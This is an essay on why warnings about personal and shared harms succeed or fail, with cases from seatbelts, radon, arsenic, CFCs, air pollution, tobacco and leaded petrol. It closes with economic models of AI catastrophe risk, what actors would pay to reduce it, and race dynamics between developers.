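*The Use of Television Publicity to Modify Seat Belt Wearing Behaviour* credits Australia's seat belt laws with major reductions in casualties. After the laws came in, some people were still getting hurt because their belts were slack, twisted or buckled over the abdomen, so a television campaign encouraged people to adjust their belts properly.

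Having a law is not enough either. *Non-seatbelt use and associated factors among Thai drivers during Songkran festival* describes a survey in which 90.4 percent of drivers had heard of the road safety campaign and 73.7 percent thought it was dangerous not to wear a seatbelt. Police had caught about a quarter of the drivers not wearing one. Even so, 46.6 percent said they did not usually wear one.

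More persistent messages can increase seat belt use, at least for a while. Suffoletto, Pacella-LaBarbara and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of a Text Message Intervention Promoting Seat Belt Use*, recruited 218 young adults who did not always wear a seat belt and sent some of them text messages for six weeks. At the end, 41 percent of those who received the messages said they always wore one, compared with 20 percent of a control group. These figures are self-reported, and six weeks is too short to show a lasting habit.

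### Radon in the home

Radon seeps out of the ground and can build up indoors, and breathing it for years can cause lung cancer. It endangers only the people in the house, who can measure it with a test kit and pay for repairs if the level is high. Yet testing and repair have remained uncommon.

Radon is very like arsenic: it is natural, undetectable by the senses, varies from one house to the next, and kills only after many years. The main differences are in what people have to do about it. In Bangladesh, testers came to the door for free and painted the result where everyone could see it, and there was often a safe well a short walk away. A homeowner worried about radon usually has to buy the test, then pay a contractor for a repair that no neighbour will notice. A price of 50 rupees put off most households in Bihar, so cost may put off homeowners too.

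Clearer advice seems to help. Bennear et al. (2012) describe a randomized experiment in which Smith and colleagues gave households information about radon in different formats. Households did more to reduce radon when the information described the risk in words and included advice on what to do above a certain level than when it gave a fuller numerical account.

### Why people ignore warnings about their own safety

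| Case | Size of the personal risk | Cost of the advised action | What people heard | What they did | What happened to the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infant sleep | About 1.5 SIDS deaths per 1,000 births in the 1980s | Almost nothing | Lay every baby on its back | Back-sleeping in the US rose from 17% to 72% | Sudden unexpected deaths fell 45% in 1990–98, partly for other reasons |
| Arsenic | High; death from chronic disease about twice as likely with continued high exposure | A daily walk to another well | Whether their own well was safe | 27–58% left unsafe wells, depending on the area | Exposure roughly halved in Araihazar, partly because of deeper wells |
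| Seatbelts | Tiny on each trip, much larger over a lifetime | A few seconds on every trip | A danger they already knew about | Little or no response to early television appeals | Casualties fell after Australia's laws |
| Radon | Varies by house; cancer after years of exposure | A test, then perhaps a costly repair | Test, and repair if the level is high | Testing and repair stayed uncommon | Persists in homes that nobody repairs |

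The effort required doesn't explain this pattern by itself, because fetching water from a neighbour's well is more trouble than fastening a belt. WaterWorld's *Well-switching can mitigate arsenic crisis* also points out social obstacles to sharing wells: most are private, and custom discourages women from leaving their family's cluster of houses. But a family with a red well learned something about its own situation and had something definite to do about it, whereas the seatbelt messages gave people no such news about themselves.

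People can also easily become too optimistic about a risk that seldom causes harm. Every trip without a crash seems to confirm that the seat belt was unnecessary, much as years without infection may have reassured Grant and Hofmann's hospital staff. Red paint marking a well as unsafe is harder to dismiss. Visible test results can also make it easier for neighbours to help. When Maertens and colleagues put placards on tested wells, or encouraged households to agree in advance to share safe ones, switching away from unsafe wells nearly doubled.

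Habit can work for or against a warning. Drivers in the 1970s had to break an old habit and remember the belt on every trip, whereas parents of a first baby have no old routine and soon settle into whichever one they start with. Well-switching also seems to have become routine, which would help explain why it lasted. A one-off repair for radon ought to be easier still, but people can postpone it indefinitely when nothing seems wrong.

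The delay before harm matters less than one might expect. Someone who discounted the future as heavily as Viscusi's appliance buyers would pay only about half a cent today to avoid a dollar of harm from cancer in twenty years. Villagers who thought that way would have had little reason to walk to another well. But some of them could see earlier effects of the poison. In the 2008 survey, 9 percent of households reported symptoms in the family.

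Robinson and colleagues note that a warning based on a single cut-off doesn't tell people whether a product is just over the line or many times as dangerous. Wells in the Araihazar study contained up to 864 micrograms of arsenic per litre, but a well with 51 would have been painted the same red. Exact figures would show the families in most danger how urgently they needed to act, but Smith's radon experiment suggests that many people do less when they have to interpret the figures themselves.

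The higher rate of switching around the Columbia team suggests that a trusted adviser may make up for some of this. But the people whom families trust can also pass on bad advice. In the Brazilian city of Pelotas, *Prevalence and associated factors of supine sleep position in 3-month-old infants* found that babies slept on their sides more often if their mothers had taken advice about sleeping position from the father or grandparents, though those mothers may have differed in other ways.

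These cases support a limited version of the first claim. Personal benefit helps, and the well-switching is better evidence of this than the smog studies because so many families accepted a daily inconvenience to protect their own health. No appeal to drive less has had a comparable effect. But personal benefit is not always enough, since American drivers still left their seat belts unfastened.

Four well-known cases cannot show how often personal-harm warnings succeed. People remember Back to Sleep because deaths fell while it was running, but they easily forget a campaign that changed nothing unless somebody measured it. Selection can also favor failures. Governments tend to pass laws where warnings have failed, so people debating regulation cite seatbelts and leave out the dangers that others quietly learned to avoid.

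## Case histories of shared harm: how information reached institutions

A Bangladeshi family could protect itself by walking to a safer well, but reducing a shared harm such as damage to the ozone layer takes action by many people. Warnings have prompted such action in different ways. Some led to laws and a treaty, while others embarrassed officials into enforcing existing rules. New evidence about whom tobacco smoke hurt changed what governments felt entitled to ban. The warning about lead in petrol had little effect for half a century.

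### Ozone: the boycott before the ban

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that were once widely used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Ozone at that height blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The two chemists told a press conference that losing a tenth of the ozone could cause as many as 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*). They called for CFC sprays to be boycotted and banned.

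American shoppers cut back on aerosol sprays before the federal ban on CFCs in aerosols began in October 1978. Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) reports that they soon reduced their demand by more than half. The EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) suggests a somewhat smaller change. CFC releases from aerosols fell 41 percent, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977. This early decline is the best counterexample to the claim that shared harms fall mainly because collective institutions act.

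Shoppers weren't the only reason companies stopped using CFCs in sprays. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using them, and other large companies followed. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, stood to lose up to a quarter of its CFC business as a result. Oregon also banned CFC aerosols, a dozen states considered bills, and federal agencies began announcing a phase-out in late 1976. By 1977 companies had good reason to switch regardless of what their customers wanted.

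The figures for 1975 are better evidence of voluntary change. Resources' *Aerosol Sprays Timing the Phaseout* reports that worldwide CFC use fell by about 15 percent between 1974 and 1975. The entire drop was in the United States, which accounted for about half of worldwide use, so American use must have fallen by roughly 30 percent in a year. The magazine attributed the drop to bad publicity, though the recession of those years may have contributed.

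Switching was also easy. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission said in 1977 that products without CFCs typically cost 8 to 19 cents less. CFCs gave a finer mist and did not burn, but shoppers had been paying only a few cents extra for these advantages, so they needed very little concern for strangers to give them up.

Fear of skin cancer probably helped, although it gave nobody a selfish reason to switch deodorants. Time's *Environment Ozone Alert* reported an estimate that continued CFC releases would eventually cause about 200 more American cases of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, each year, on top of an existing 8,400. That is about one extra case per million Americans from the whole world's emissions, so switching did almost nothing to reduce a person's own risk.

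Shoppers may not have seen it that way. Sunstein thinks they responded to the danger because skin cancer is easy to picture and giving up spray cans was no real hardship. If he is right, people heeded a warning about shared harm partly because it felt like a warning about personal harm. Either way, the boycott is poor evidence of how much people will sacrifice for strangers.

It also affected only aerosols, where CFCs were cheapest to replace. Refrigerators and air conditioners had no inexpensive alternative, and by the mid-1980s growth in CFC use for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than offset the fall in aerosols. DuPont had stopped funding research on substitutes because customers would not pay more for them while they could still buy CFCs. Most Europeans took little interest, and European CFC producers overtook American ones.

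### From the ban to the Montreal Protocol

American regulators acted against CFCs before they had proof of harm. In September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences advised that the government could safely take up to two more years to gather data. CFCs had probably thinned the ozone layer by only half a percent so far, too little to detect against natural variation of as much as 5 percent. Within a month, agencies were announcing plans to phase out CFC sprays.

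The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used the Toxic Substances Control Act, a 1976 law that DuPont had helped draft, to ban CFC propellants in nonessential products. Sunstein reports that aerosol production then fell by nearly 95 percent. In 1977 Congress also gave the EPA power over any substance that might "reasonably be anticipated" to damage the stratosphere and endanger health.

Agreement between countries took another decade. European governments doubted the science and worried about jobs, and Britain, home of the major producer Imperial Chemical Industries, led the resistance. In 1985 scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40 percent since 1957. The following year, DuPont publicly supported international limits.

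Maxwell and Briscoe attribute DuPont's change of mind largely to profit. The collapse in aerosol sales had left American producers with too much capacity, and CFC prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, but only if governments took CFCs off the market. Maxwell and Briscoe call such alliances between companies and environmentalists coalitions of "the green and the greedy". Dialogue Earth emphasizes that progress on substitutes made policy easier long before the treaty. Policy also affected progress on substitutes, because chemists had identified several by the late 1970s but companies had little reason to develop them until they expected regulation.

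In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC use by 1998. Developing countries got ten extra years and, from 1990, money to help pay for the change. The members later tightened the rules repeatedly. Andersen and colleagues report that by 2017 the members had phased out 99 percent of the chemicals the treaty controls, and that atmospheric levels of these chemicals were falling.

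### Why Montreal succeeded and Kyoto did not

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was supposed to do for greenhouse gases what Montreal had done for CFCs. It set limits for rich countries and none for China or India, and the United States never ratified it. Sunstein explains the difference mainly by what each treaty offered the United States, according to influential estimates at the time:

| Billions of dollars, for the United States only | Benefits | Costs |
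|---|---|---|
| Montreal, with all members complying | 3,575 | 21 |
| Montreal's limits, United States acting alone | 1,373 | 21 |
| Kyoto, with all members complying | 12 | 325 |
| Kyoto's limits, United States acting alone | About 0 | 325 |

The Montreal figures are in 1985 dollars and the Kyoto figures in 1990 dollars, but the difference is too large for inflation to matter. Even if no other country cut CFCs, the United States stood to gain about $65 for every dollar it spent on cutting its own. The country therefore had an overwhelming selfish reason to stop everyone using hairspray, even though an individual American shopper had no such reason to give it up. This made the United States a pivotal actor, like Olson's owner of vast estates.

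The United States could not protect the ozone layer alone because other countries' emissions were growing. The EPA expected half the ozone layer to disappear by 2100 without controls, 49 percent if only the United States acted, and 1.2 percent with the treaty. The benefits of acting alone came mostly from delaying the damage, so the United States had good reason both to start by itself and to press others to join.

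The dollar figures are less reliable than they look. The estimate for Montreal counts skin cancers as far ahead as 2165 and gives unusually heavy weight to the distant future. The EPA may also have wanted the treaty to look good. Sunstein's argument depends only on officials having believed that the comparison was roughly right. In reply, Magraw (2008) objects that cost-benefit analysis cannot meaningfully settle questions such as whether to ratify Kyoto. He also argues that Sunstein underestimates how many more activities contribute to climate change than to ozone depletion, and how many more measures it would take to address it.

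Scott Barrett, who ran the threshold experiments with Dannenberg, puts more weight on how the two treaties work. In *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol* (1998), he calculated that the total benefits of Kyoto's cuts should exceed their costs if countries made them as cheaply as possible, but doubted that the treaty would deliver them. *Prisoners to me, me, me*, a Times Higher Education review of his later book, summarizes his reasons for Montreal's success: the health benefits were huge, the cost to rich countries was modest, poorer countries received compensation, and members could restrict trade with countries that did not comply.

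Trade restrictions stop a factory from moving to a country outside the treaty and selling its CFCs back to members, a problem that economists call *leakage*. They also make staying out more expensive as more countries join, because an outsider loses access to more markets. A country that would free ride when the treaty has ten members may be unable to afford it when there are a hundred.

American self-interest explains why the United States led, but not why India joined. Resources' *Spray Cans and Ozone Depletion* had pointed out that melanoma mainly threatens light-skinned people, so many countries had little direct reason to give up CFCs. For them, compensation and access to markets probably mattered more than skin cancer.

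Kyoto had no comparable penalty, and by 2003 many members were far from meeting their targets. Spain's emissions had risen by 42 percent since 1990, although its target allowed a rise of only 15 percent. Canada's had risen by 24 percent, although it had promised a 6 percent cut. Sunstein expected a majority of the European members to miss their targets. They did better than that, partly by buying credits for cuts made elsewhere, but Canada withdrew in 2011 without penalty and global emissions kept rising.

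### Monitors and complaints that put pressure on officials

Information can also reduce a shared harm without a new law. In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing began measuring fine particles in the air, and the State Department later published hourly readings from embassies and consulates around the world. Many host cities had no reliable monitors of their own.

Jha and La Nauze (2022), in *US Embassy air-quality tweets led to global health benefits*, used satellite estimates to study pollution after the monitors arrived, because many cities had no earlier ground measurements. The study covered 466 cities, 50 of which had embassy monitors, according to CREA's *U.S. embassy AQ data halt*. Fine-particle pollution fell by 2 to 4 micrograms per cubic metre in the cities with monitors. The estimated benefit for the median city was 303 fewer premature deaths a year, according to AIChE's *Real-Time Air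 Quality Monitoring Linked to Drop in Pollution* (2022).

Somebody must have cut emissions to produce this result, because self-protection, such as wearing face masks, doesn't clean a city's air. The economist Marshall Burke, whom Schoenberger quotes, presumes that greater awareness pushed local officials to act. But the State Department did not choose cities at random, and it may have installed monitors where concern about pollution was already growing. In that case, some of the improvement would have happened without the monitors.

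An experiment in China tested official pressure more directly. In *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned factories to different kinds of citizen complaint whenever they broke pollution limits. Some complaints went to the regulator publicly on social media and others privately. Public complaints substantially reduced violations and emissions, while private ones had a smaller effect.

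Both kinds of complaint reported a violation, so the difference probably came from who else could see the complaint. An earlier version of the study supports this, because regulators made more effort when the researchers added "likes" and "shares" to the posts. Buntaine and colleagues suggest that public complaints made officials worry less about economic growth and more about unrest.

The researchers also checked whether regulators had neglected other factories to deal with the ones people complained about. They arranged for a larger share of factories to draw complaints in some prefectures than in others, and found no offsetting increase in pollution elsewhere.

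For the same effort, a citizen can do much more about air pollution by complaining than by driving less. One post takes a few minutes and may help bring a whole factory within the law. But somebody still has to write the post, and everyone else gets the cleaner air without doing anything. Complaining also depends on existing institutions. China already had emission limits, a regulator who could enforce them and, as the 2035 Initiative's *Public Participation in Governance Strengthens Pollution Enforcement* stresses, official channels for citizens' complaints.

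Governments can also cut off the information. The State Department stopped publishing the embassy readings in March 2025, and Environmental Health News' *U.S. stops global air quality monitoring at embassies* quotes a spokesperson who blamed the budget. Yet Jha and La Nauze had calculated that the monitors paid for themselves, because cleaner air reduced diplomats' hardship pay. Achanta and Aung (2025) report in *Air quality indicators* that a journal then withdrew its acceptance of their paper on air pollution in Indian megacities because the raw data were no longer public.

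### Second-hand smoke and the harm principle

In Beijing, everyone already knew that smog harmed the public. With tobacco smoke, governments first had to learn that it harmed anyone besides smokers.

The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer. Over the next 25 years, the share of American adults who smoked fell from about 42 to 25 percent, so this personal-harm warning changed many people's behaviour even though quitting is hard. But governments mostly relied on warning labels, taxes and limits on advertising, and seldom prohibited adults from smoking.

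One reason was a widely held view about what laws are for, which philosophers call the *harm principle*. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good is not a sufficient reason. On this view, the state may warn smokers about cancer, but whether to risk it is their decision.

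In 1981 the epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama published a study of more than 91,000 non-smoking wives in Japan. Those married to heavy smokers died of lung cancer about twice as often as those married to non-smokers. The tobacco industry attacked the study, but other studies supported it, and in 1986 the Surgeon General concluded that second-hand smoke causes disease in healthy non-smokers. Congress banned smoking on short domestic flights from 1988 and on nearly all domestic flights from 1990. California banned smoking in most indoor workplaces from 1995, and Ireland included pubs and restaurants in a national workplace ban in 2004.

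As in Viscusi's model of a dangerous product, a warning on the packet did not make smokers pay for the harm to their colleagues. After the new evidence on secondhand smoke, smokers could no longer say that the risk was theirs alone, and bartenders who breathed smoke all night could ask for the same protection as workers exposed to other toxic fumes.

Shared harm therefore weakens a person's selfish reason to heed a warning but strengthens a government's justification for compelling everyone to heed it.

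Motorcycle helmet laws fit this pattern. In 1976 Congress stopped penalizing states that did not require helmets, and about half the states soon repealed or weakened their laws after riders argued that the risk was their own business. But seatbelt laws survived the same objection, so the harm principle can hinder laws against personal harm without always preventing them.

The smoking bans had causes besides the scientific evidence. In 1975, many people objected to smoke mainly as a nuisance, and Minnesota restricted smoking in public places that year, six years before Hirayama's study. By the late 1980s, the earlier warning that smoking harms smokers had reduced them to a little over a quarter of American adults, which made them easier to outvote.

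### Leaded petrol: a warning that went unheeded for fifty years

Strong evidence of harm to others does not always lead to a law. In the 1920s American companies began adding tetraethyl lead to petrol to make engines run smoothly. In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey died of lead poisoning, and dozens more fell ill. At a federal conference in May 1925, public-health experts warned that exhaust could slowly poison the population.

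The government appointed a committee, which studied drivers and garage workers for a few months and found no good grounds for a ban on leaded gasoline. The committee recommended that the government fund further research, but the government left most of it to industry-funded scientists. For the next four decades, these scientists assured regulators that the lead in people's bodies was natural and harmless. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that typical levels were about a hundred times higher than natural ones.

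Olson's theory helps explain the delay. A few companies, including General Motors, Standard Oil and DuPont, shared the profits from leaded petrol, so each had a large stake in defending it. The harm was spread over tens of millions of families, and nobody could trace a particular child's lower test score to a particular car. As with Olson's unorganized consumers, no family had enough at stake to pay for a campaign of its own.

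Lead was also being phased out of petrol before regulators fully accepted the health argument. From 1975 most new American cars had catalytic converters to reduce smog, and lead ruins a converter, so the EPA required petrol stations to sell unleaded petrol. The agency then used the evidence about children to justify much stricter limits, and in 1985 it cut the amount of lead allowed in petrol by about 90 percent. Americans' average blood lead level fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

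Almost none of this depended on drivers' concern for others. When drivers of older cars could choose between the two fuels, many bought leaded petrol because it was a few cents cheaper, and some drivers of newer cars used it illegally. In the aerosol boycott, by contrast, the choice that protected others did not cost more.

DuPont made both lead additives and CFCs. Regulation of CFCs offered it a profitable new market, but a ban on lead offered the additive makers nothing comparable. Having only a few producers can therefore help or hinder regulation, because a small group is easy to bring into an agreement but can also easily organize against one.

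### Whether private remedies weaken the demand for shared ones

In 1987 newspapers reported that the US interior secretary, Donald Hodel, had suggested hats, sunglasses and sunscreen as an alternative to an ozone treaty. Critics ridiculed the idea, and that year the Senate voted 80 to 2 for strong action on ozone. But such proposals raise a more general worry that people who can protect themselves will stop asking for the hazard to be removed.

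In *Shopping Our Way to Safety* (2007), the sociologist Andrew Szasz describes Americans who respond to pollution by buying bottled water, filters and organic food. He calls this an *inverted quarantine*, because healthy people isolate themselves from a dangerous environment instead of isolating the danger. Szasz thinks these purchases often protect people less than they believe, but make them feel safe enough that they put less pressure on governments to clean up the water supply. The richest people can buy the most protection, and they also tend to have the most political influence.

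Burton-Chellew's game, in which cooperation fell when the richer players faced less risk, is consistent with Szasz's argument. But Szasz's evidence is mostly historical, and it cannot show how much people who bought filters would have demanded without them. Willis and Schor (2012) found that Americans who shop for ethical or environmental reasons tend to be more politically active than others, perhaps because the same concerned people do both.

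After China's smog crisis of January 2013, sales of face masks and household air cleaners rose sharply, while the government expanded its monitoring and created pollution alerts, according to *Air Pollution in Major Chinese Cities*. Private protection did not prevent public action. But the same frightening news drove both, so it is hard to tell whether private protection weakened public pressure, which might have been even greater if nobody could have bought an air cleaner.

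In *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022), the behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein distinguish two kinds of policy. An *i-frame* policy tries to change individuals' choices within the existing system, for example by telling households how to save energy. An *s-frame* policy changes the system itself through taxes, laws or new infrastructure. They argue that researchers, including themselves, have spent too much effort on i-frame policies, whose effects are usually small. They say companies have encouraged this because it shifts responsibility onto customers. One of their examples is BP, the oil company that popularized the idea of a personal carbon footprint.

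The best evidence that one kind of policy can displace the other comes from experiments by Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019). People were less likely to support a carbon tax when the researchers also offered them a policy that would automatically enrol households in green electricity plans. The effect disappeared when the researchers explained how little the enrolment policy would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. Apparently people had used the easier policy to avoid the expensive one. In Japan, Werfel (2017) found that people who had just completed a checklist of the ways they saved energy at home were less supportive of a carbon tax.

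By contrast, Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021) found that asking people to think about their own environmental behaviour rarely reduced their support for climate policy and sometimes increased it. All these studies used surveys to measure stated support, which may not predict how people vote. Defenders of household measures also reply that a government can use both kinds of policy, as Viscusi proposed for saving energy.

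The history of CFCs supports both sides. The boycott made regulation easier by shrinking the market that companies were defending and encouraging them to find alternatives, which Sunstein thinks softened their opposition. But Maxwell and Briscoe report that once CFCs had gone from spray cans, public interest faded so much that the industry hardly needed its new lobbying group to prevent further rules. Americans had dealt with the part of the problem they could see, and for several years few of them pressed for action on refrigerators and air conditioners.

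The boycott also differs from Szasz's bottled water because giving up CFC sprays is abatement, while buying bottled water is self-protection. People who boycott sprays are still exposed to other people's emissions, so they still have a reason to want a law, unlike people who believe a filter has solved the problem at home.

### Conditions that helped

| Shared harm | Who had to change | Substitute | Body with authority | How others could check |
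|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | A few chemical companies and their customers | Cheap for sprays, costlier for cooling | National regulators, then a treaty with trade penalties | Production reports and air samples |
| Factory pollution in China | Individual plants | Cleaner operation within existing limits | Local regulators | Measured emissions and public complaints |
| Second-hand smoke | Smokers and the owners of indoor spaces | Smoking outside | Legislatures and employers | Anyone in the room could see |
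| Leaded petrol | A few additive makers, refiners and carmakers | Unleaded petrol, at a few cents more | The EPA, from the 1970s | Fuel tests |
| Greenhouse gases | Almost every industry and household | Expensive or missing for many uses in the 1990s | No world authority, and weak penalties under Kyoto | Fairly easy for fuel, harder for farms and forests |

The availability of a substitute seems to have mattered most. It made switching easier for customers and, in DuPont's case, gave a producer something to gain. But we cannot tell from five cases that researchers know well how much each condition contributed, especially since the conditions tend to occur together. Companies are more likely to look for a substitute when they expect a regulator to act, and regulators are more likely to act when they know of a substitute.

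A government can also give up authority it has created. The EPA's power to limit greenhouse gases from vehicles rested on its formal finding that the gases endanger public health. *Rebuilding GeoHealth* (2026) reports that the agency rescinded this finding in 2026 and that states and environmental groups are challenging the decision in court.

Compliance needs checking even under a successful treaty. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the main chemicals banned under the Montreal Protocol, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government increased inspections, and within about two years emissions had returned to roughly their earlier level.

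## Models of AI catastrophe risk: whose harm and whose decision

People in eastern China made CFC-11 after it was banned, even though they relied on the ozone layer like everyone else. The people who build advanced AI would also share the harm if it caused a catastrophe, and could themselves be killed. Whether this gives them a selfish reason to heed a warning depends on how much their own decisions change the risk.

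Four kinds of actor might hear a warning about AI catastrophe: a person who uses an AI system, an employee of the laboratory that builds it, the company's leaders, and a government. If AI killed everyone, all of them would lose about equally, but they differ in what each can do about the risk.

### What one decision is worth

Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, puts a dollar value on reducing the risk. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules, so removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to an average American. That is more than a year's economic output per person, about $85,000. The figure counts only the value of the person's own life, not any concern for other people or future generations.

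Suppose, for illustration, that AI has 1.2 billion users and that the 1 percent risk would disappear if they all quit together. If each user contributed equally to the risk, one who quit would gain $100,000 divided by 1.2 billion, or about $0.00008. The table repeats the calculation for the other actors, also with invented group sizes.

| Actor | Number who would have to stop together | Own gain from one actor's share |
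|---|---|---|
| User | 1.2 billion | $0.00008 |
| Laboratory employee | 20,000 | $5 |
| Head of a developer | 5 | $20,000 |
| US government, counting 330 million citizens | 2 | $16.5 trillion |

A selfish user, like the smog driver, would not give up a minute's convenience for so little. Even if the risk were 10 percent, the user's share would be less than a tenth of a cent.

A user may need much less concern for strangers than the smog driver to have reason to quit. If 8 billion people each valued their lives as Americans do, one user's share of the reduction in risk would be worth about $670,000 to everyone else. Someone who cared about strangers only 0.001 times as much as about themselves would then have reason to give up a service worth $600 to them, whereas the driver had to care 0.16 times as much to give up $8. But this assumes that the risk falls in proportion to the number of users,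 which is doubtful. A company that loses a customer can raise money from investors instead and may not change its plans at all, so the benefit to others from quitting is very uncertain.

Users can't protect themselves privately either. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley describe self-sustaining colonies, perhaps far underground, whose residents would be permanently cut off from the world and trained to rebuild civilization. They class such refuges among the projects that do little for people alive today. People can reduce their households' exposure to smog by staying indoors and to arsenic by changing wells, but a person worried about AI has no comparable precaution. This at least makes it less likely that private protection will weaken demand for a public remedy, the problem Szasz saw with bottled water.

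Using AI also brings benefits, mainly to the user. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, expect people and firms to hand decisions to AI because it cuts costs and raises productivity. A firm that would rather keep humans in charge may have to hand over decisions too when its rivals do. In their model, by contrast, a planner acting for all of humanity would pay heavily to reduce the risk of extinction, and might refuse to develop the technology if that risk could not be eliminated.

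A laboratory employee has more influence than a user but also more to lose. If a life is valued at $10 million, a selfish employee should give up $300,000 in salary only if doing so lowers their own risk of death by at least 3 percentage points. Very few employees could lower it that much by resigning, because the laboratory can hire someone else. But an employee may know about a danger that outsiders have not seen. As with the complaints about Chinese factories, reporting the danger to a regulator could achieve much more than resigning, if an institution exists to act on the report.

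### Why a government has reason to pay

Jones works out how much a purely selfish population should spend to reduce the risk. If s is the share of national income that it spends, the best choice satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × size of the risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones takes 0.01 as a cautious figure. The risk is 1 percent, and an average American's remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption. Multiplying the three gives 0.018, which would justify spending about 1.8 percent of national income.

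In the full model, the effectiveness of spending changes as spending rises. Jones's central case assumes that half of the risk is avoidable and that spending a whole year's national income would remove half of that avoidable part. The best choice is then to spend 15.8 percent of national income every year for a decade, or 8.3 percent if the risk is 0.5 percent. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of national income in response to COVID-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent.

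Nobody has measured how effectively money reduces AI risk, so these percentages are much less certain than they look. Jones also finds that the right amount to spend is sometimes nothing, mainly when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

Jones describes the calculation as selfish, but the person in the model represents the whole population, and everyone pays at once. Selfish people might therefore vote for a tax to fund AI safety, as they might for the rule against driving on smoggy days, but none of them would have a reason to contribute alone.

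Shulman and Thornley make a similar case using the methods the US government already applies to road safety and pollution. They consider catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people, whether from AI, nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Using published estimates, they put an average American's risk of dying in one at about 1 percent over the next decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. They acknowledge that the AI part of this estimate is the most speculative.

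They then assess a set of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. It includes vaccine research, monitoring wastewater for new diseases, arms control, and research on AI safety. Their calculation runs as follows:

1. The measures reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.
2. Since the catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
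3. Among 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
4. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. Discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

The benefit exceeds the cost, and about $517 billion of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, so the case for government action does not depend on how much anyone values future generations. Its weakest point is the estimate that the measures would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend this figure only as a low bar, asking the reader to imagine a thousand worlds like this one and agree that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. AI safety and governance also account for no more than $10 billion of the budget, and most of the rest goes to preventing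 pandemics, so readers can infer little from the total about how much safer AI would become.

The cost is about $1,200 per American, and the benefit is about $2,000. If only one American gave $1,200, that person would get back far less than a cent.

### The argument that the builders would die too

The comparison with smog may fail for the head of a company or a government, who has much more influence than a user. A factory owner can avoid the smog by living upwind, but a developer could not escape human extinction, so one who believed the warning ought to stop out of self-interest, as a driver might fasten a seatbelt.

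In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply this reasoning to governments. They argue that a US race towards *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than any human, is extremely dangerous under the assumptions its supporters usually make. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If both hold, they argue, a race makes war between great powers and loss of control over the AI more likely. They conclude that the situation is "a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner’s dilemma".

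In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does too, and races only because it fears the other will. The blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), by a philosophy teacher, rejects the first model in its title. The teacher reports that many students ask, "Why are we still building this?" once they grasp the argument about extinction. The post also quotes the opposing view: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button."

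A developer who believes the warning may not stop, even without a rival. A founder who would lose $1 billion by stopping, and who values her own life at $10 billion, would benefit from stopping only if it lowered her risk of death by more than 10 percentage points. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. A founder who accepted those estimates would be close to undecided, even if stopping eliminated the entire risk.

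She may also hope that AI will save her life, since the builders share the benefits as well as the harm. In earlier work, Jones found that people could rationally accept fairly large risks from AI if it reduced mortality from other causes.

The people who build AI systems are also not a random sample of those who have heard the warning. Shulman and Thornley point out that, other things being equal, those who most underestimate the danger are the most likely to deploy a dangerous system. People who take the warning seriously may never start an AI company, or may leave one. If nine of the ten groups that could build the system are persuaded to stop, the outcome for everyone still depends on the tenth group's decision.

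### How a shared loss can drop out of the decision

Rivals make the founder's decision harder. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two players racing for *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that can match human thinking across most tasks. Tan argues that the size of a catastrophe they would share may have no effect on whether they deploy it.

Tan writes V for the value of AGI, I for the cost of deploying it, and π for the probability that it is safe. If it is unsafe, each player loses D. The player who deploys second gets a share S of the value. So the player who deploys first can expect

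(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

while the other can expect

SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, because an unsafe system harms both players whoever deploys it. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the advantage of deploying first:

(1 − 2S)πV − I

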